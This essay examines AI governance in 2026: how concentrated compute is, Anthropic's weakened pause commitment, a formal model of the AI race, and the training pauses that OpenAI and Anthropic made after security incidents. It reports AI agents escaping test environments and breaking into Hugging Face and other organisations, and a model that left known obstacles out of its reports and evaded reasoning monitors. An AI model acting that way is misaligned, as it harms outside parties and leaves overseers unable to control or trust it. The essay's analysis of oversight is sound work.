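The loop makes one part of oversight easier. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that regulators can find, count and restrict computing power much more easily than data or algorithms, and that only a few companies produce advanced chips. Growing costs also limit who can buy enough of these chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power.

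Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated as spending has grown. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In its data on AI supercomputers, companies' share of computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and governments and universities held most of the rest. About three-quarters of this supercomputing power was in the United States and 15% was in China. A regulator could therefore cover most of the world's large training runs with the cooperation of only a few companies and two governments.

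The sites are also hard to hide. Epoch AI, a non-profit organisation, estimates the size of data centres from satellite images and building permits. A government with the power to inspect a site should be able to learn much more. But satellite images do not show what the chips are doing. Epoch AI calculates that a laboratory with the equivalent of a million H100 chips could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. A regulator would need the operator's records to tell one enormous run from many smaller ones.

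Developers who follow the leaders are harder for regulators to find because they can use less computing power. A cluster of 100,000 chips like DeepSeek's could have trained its V3 model in little more than a day. As methods improve, more developers will be able to build dangerous models without a data centre big enough to attract attention. The concentration of computing power therefore helps regulators most with new capabilities, in the months before others can reproduce them cheaply.

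A company that has become important to its country's economy can ask its government to defend it, which can make the company harder to punish. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The EU can easily locate Google, but it also depends on American cloud services and trade.

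Regulators also have less power over models that companies use only internally. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Uuk explains that it was unclear whether the AI Office could act, because the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release. This is a serious gap if unreleased models are speeding up AI research. SB 53 partly addresses it by requiring large developers to send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use, but it does not require an independent evaluator to check those assessments.

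## Company promises to pause, and the pauses of 2026

Few laws limit what a developer does with a model before releasing it, so the main limits at that stage are the company's own rules. A developer that follows them by stopping training or holding back a model gives its rivals time to catch up, and it still has to pay for its computing power. If the compute feedback loop keeps increasing what companies lose by delaying, we would expect them to weaken or ignore their rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its firmest promise to pause, but within months both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused anyway.

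### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, copying the system that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model would reach the third level if, for example, it could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe with a biological weapon. Each level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to test its models each time effective compute grew fourfold, and to pause training or delay release if a model reached a level before that level's safeguards were ready.

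Anthropic's promise always had exceptions. The first version allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards disaster. A revision in October 2024 added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same danger point without them. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangerous abilities and requires safeguards at each. It has had a similar clause about rivals since April 2025.

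These frameworks affected what the companies built. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third-level protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The protections were ready in time, so the release did not test whether Anthropic would pause.

Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic now publishes "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it sets and grades itself. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who also led the 2020 study of scaling laws, told Time that promises by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an article in the newsletter Tech Trenches. If a careful developer stops and the others don't,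 less careful companies will build the most capable models.

The newsletter counters that only one line in the old policy could have prevented a release, and that Anthropic removed it once it had become expensive. Investors valued the company at around $4 billion when it made the promise and at $380 billion in the month it dropped the promise. Anthropic also already had competition in 2023, when OpenAI was far ahead in sales. Kaplan's argument could still be right, because a promise can be a mistake from the start. But a promise is most useful when keeping it requires a sacrifice, and his argument would also justify breaking almost any safety promise that rivals had not made.

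### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modeled this incentive in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of caution s between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

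A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses caution s, the follower can win only by choosing less than s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. The follower therefore cuts its caution to overtake whenever

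s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e

The leader can't be more cautious than Δ/e, the lead divided by the enmity, without losing the race. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the limit is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead raises the limit to 0.5.

More competitors make the race more dangerous because the top two teams are usually closer in capability. Knowing more about rivals also makes it more dangerous. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each choose a caution of 0.5. If they know everything, the winner's caution averages 0.33. A team that knows a rival is just behind it has to hurry, while a team that doesn't know its rivals' capabilities has less reason to give up safety for a lead it may already have.

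Anthropic's revised policy resembles this result, since the company's willingness to stop depends on how far ahead it is. The two leading developers were very close in 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

But AI companies have more reason to pause than the teams in the model do. The teams run one race with one winner, but developers release a new AI model every few months, and a company that falls behind can still earn tens of billions of dollars. The teams also choose their level of caution once and get no warning before the disaster. Real developers can have a smaller accident, learn from it and change course. The company responsible for an accident may face lawsuits and investigations, so the accident hurts it more than its rivals. In the model, all caution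 slows a team down, but some safety work makes a real product more useful to its buyers.

### What stopped in 2026, and for how long

The pauses followed security incidents in which AI agents being tested gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. In the most serious, in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

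On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Immediately after the break-in, it had also stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters on tasks where they could run code or reach the internet. It resumed these tasks one at a time under stricter controls, but a significant number were still on hold in mid-August, as was its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

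During the pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI later acknowledged in a statement that the pause "did not halt all research". The company restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

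Anthropic reported its own pauses on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations. It had also paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated workplaces where models practise tasks, for several weeks. It released Fable 5.1 the day after the report.

OpenAI paused work again after a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet on 20 September. This pause was broader, covering the training of its most capable models and their internal use with tools. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement that this work resumed on 1 October, after at most 11 days. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but OpenAI's statement dates it to 20 September.

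In late September OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI still sold a smaller model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol.

| | What stopped | For how long | What followed |
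|---|---|---|---|
| June | Customers' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | several weeks | restored in early July |
| July and August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models intended for release | two weeks | GPT-6 Astra released from 3 September |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | not published | run restarted |
| Summer | Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | several weeks | Fable 5.1 released on 1 September |
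| 20 September | OpenAI's training and internal tool use of its most capable models | up to 11 days | restarted on 1 October |
| Late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | permanently | GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |

Competition therefore does not always prevent pauses. Two companies competing for the same customers stopped valuable work, and one of them cancelled a flagship model. The evidence better fits the weaker prediction that competition limits pauses. The training pauses lasted weeks, covered only part of each company's work and started after something had gone wrong. Neither company stopped because a model had reached a limit set long in advance, the kind of pause Anthropic promised in 2023. OpenAI came closest when it kept some work on hold because Astra might have reached the Critical threshold.

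Some of the changes outlasted the pauses. OpenAI now trains its most capable models on stored copies of web pages, without access to the live internet. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) notes that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted whether the safety gains would justify the burden for one company acting alone. Adler thought researchers might have to move into the data centres, but OpenAI avoided that by using its offline copy of the web. Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI was not acting entirely alone. The race model does not account for a technical solution making caution much easier, as this one did.

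Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents attack its own training systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the outside. The pause had given OpenAI time to find these problems, though nobody outside the company can tell how many remain.

### How safe were the models that came next?

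Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. They share one underlying model, but only organisations vetted by Anthropic can use Mythos, which lacks Fable's restrictions on dangerous biology and cybersecurity requests. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) explains that an older Opus model answers the requests that Fable blocks. Anthropic can therefore earn money from a dangerous model without offering all its abilities to everyone. Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. This may be because its filters make fewer mistakes or because they let more dangerous requests through.

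Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. The Preparedness Framework compares that threshold to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behaved as intended, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading the automated checks that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

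OpenAI said it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of poor reporting, but the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, did worse than GPT-6 Astra on a related measure. GPT-6.2 Astra could still be much better than the cancelled model, but outsiders can't compare the two unless OpenAI publishes the cancelled model's results. The cancellation shows that OpenAI was willing to hold back a model, but not that it waited to release another until the problem was solved.

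### The cost of a pause and the cost of a late release

A company that pauses training can keep selling its existing models, but it loses some use of its chips and may release its next model later. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that was for research, two weeks of research compute cost about $960 million. OpenAI stopped only part of its research. If the runs it stopped took 9.6% of research compute, the share that final training runs had in 2024, the idle chips would have cost about $92 million. Reinforcement learning has grown since 2024, so the share may have been higher, but OpenAI could also have used some of the chips for other work.

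Permanent safeguards may cost more than a short pause. OpenAI wrote in August that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitors. If that activity took a quarter of OpenAI's compute budget, monitoring it would cost $2.5 billion a year, about 27 times the cost of the idle chips in the previous estimate.

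Delaying a release affects sales. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If Anthropic released a model late, most customers would keep using the previous one for a while, so the company would not lose all of that revenue. But those customers would also have more time to try a rival's model.

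OpenAI's autumn revenue gives a rough idea of the size of the loss. The company's run rate stayed near $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, after its plan for an October flagship had fallen through. The weak debut of GPT-6.2, which the Wall Street Journal's sources blamed, can't explain the flat October because that model came out on 17 November. Anthropic, which had just released Opus 5.5, grew by 14% in October. If GPT-6.1 Astra had let OpenAI grow as fast, OpenAI's run rate would have reached $57 billion, or about $600 million more a month. This estimate is probably too high, because Opus 5.5 would have attracted customers anyway and users might have disliked GPT-6.1 too.

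In another case, Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic abruptly suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, then restored it after reworking the safeguards. Ramp estimates that Fable 5 accounted for 8% of business spending on Anthropic's models in July. At Anthropic's July run rate, 8% of revenue is about $430 million a month. The suspension would have cost Anthropic less than that per month, because many customers could switch to Opus.

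A training pause becomes expensive in the same way if it delays a release. OpenAI still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September after its August pause, but a six-month pause would almost certainly have prevented that. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six months of progress is seven points, more than three times GPT-6 Astra's lead over Fable 5.1. Companies that can afford a two-week pause may therefore still refuse a long one, and the events of 2026 did not test whether they would.

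### Calls to slow down together

An agreement that slows everyone should make it easier for a company that fears falling behind to be cautious. Anthropic has repeatedly taken this position. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, it argued that the world should keep open the option of slowing down, but Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. On 31 August, Anthropic called for the industry to coordinate on safety and the pace of development.

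OpenAI was moving in the same direction. In late August, it joined Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations in an open letter calling for a coordinated response to AI-related cyber threats. On the call announcing the release of OpenAI's most powerful model, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said developers must "be willing to slow down or withhold further scaling" when they lack confidence in safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

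Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. He argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well, as Moran reports. Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied three days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

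Outside evaluators have since reported from inside both companies. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, published in November, must have begun by about 20 August, before Amodei's essay. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. These investigations show that outsiders working inside a company can learn things that tests of a finished product would miss, but they are not evidence that evaluators can stop a company from continuing.

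The second step has had less visible effect. Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models eight days apart in November, both priced lower than the versions they replaced. A real agreement would need a shared measure of progress and a way to detect cheating, and it would have to include Google, Meta, xAI and probably the Chinese developers. American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit production, so the companies may need the government's permission.

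The American government chose a looser arrangement. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement for the companies to police themselves. Each company would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new Super Intelligence Force.

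The reported terms of the accord don't limit how fast companies develop AI. On the day of the signing, Trump vowed never to "stifle" the industry. An auditor with full access and the ability to publish its findings could still make a company's own rules harder to ignore. But a company that promises only to publish roadmaps could pass an audit without slowing down.

### What Anthropic told its investors

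Six weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic filed its prospectus, warning investors that new models might develop too quickly for the company to evaluate them and put safeguards in place, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Using AI to build AI could also copy a flaw from one model into the next, where it would be hard to detect. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning that Anthropic might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" if dangerous abilities were discovered after release.

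Companies list many unlikely dangers in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are not forecasts. But they carry more legal weight than an essay. The State of AI notes that a company is liable for what it tells potential shareholders in such statements, whereas Anthropic's earlier talk of extreme danger helped it stand out from its competitors.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, Yeni Şafak reports. thezvi reads the filing as committing the company to embedded evaluators, but to the rest of Amodei's plan only if the whole industry joins in. thezvi also says that Anthropic's main business plan is to have its AI improve itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Investors are therefore paying for the kind of acceleration whose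 speed Amodei wants to control.

Wanting everyone to slow down is consistent with refusing to do so alone, just as a country can propose disarmament and keep its army until others agree. But this position commits Anthropic to very little as long as no agreement exists, and its statements about danger don't show when it would stop.

Pressure from shareholders can't fully explain the refusal either. According to thezvi, Anthropic's founders collectively hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so other shareholders can't outvote them on those matters. The company also still held most of the money it had raised, so it could afford a long delay. The compute contracts it signed are a stronger constraint. They make a pause more expensive, because most of the payments fall due whether or not Anthropic has a new model to sell.

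### Does revenue pay for safety?

Some people in the industry would object that this account treats money only as a threat to safety, when the loop can make AI safer as well as more powerful. They would argue that businesses want models that follow instructions, protect confidential data and don't break things, so the most careful developer should win these customers. A profitable company can also pay for research that a poor one can't.

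GPT-6.1 Astra partly supports this. An agent that exceeds its authority can delete a customer's files or send a message that nobody approved, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to withhold the model. Anthropic has also shown that a successful company can turn down an important customer. It refused to remove restrictions that the US Department of Defense objected to, citing concerns about mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was still about 13 times that of a year earlier, according to figures reported by Moran.

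Customers reacted much less to the security incidents than this argument implies. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, when the Hugging Face break-in happened. NDTV reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations. Its growth did slow that quarter, but most explanations involve the quality of its models, its rivals and its shortage of compute. Sales might have grown faster without the incidents, and many buyers sign contracts that they can't leave immediately, but the incidents didn't cause demand to collapse at either company.

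One likely reason is that these incidents mostly harmed people who weren't the developers' customers. Buyers were unhappy with how Fable stored their data, which affected them directly. A bank has much less reason to change supplier when an unreleased model attacks someone else's server during a test. The market can therefore reward a developer for protecting its customers, but offers little reward for protecting everyone else. The catastrophic dangers that the frameworks address are mainly dangers to people other than customers.

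The companies can afford more safety research than they could in 2023. OpenAI has set aside "substantial compute" for continuous attacks on its own systems, and a small laboratory could not afford the monitoring that OpenAI described in August. Anthropic has committed $200 million, equal to 0.6% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, for work with governments on AI's effects on the economy and society, but this is not technical safety research. OpenAI's audited accounts, as Zitron reports them, do not list safety spending separately. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether safety spending has grown as fast as spending on capability.

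OpenAI once set a target that outsiders might have been able to check. In July 2023 it promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of very powerful AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team had never received the promised compute. Falling sales do not explain the reported shortfall, since OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in 2024.
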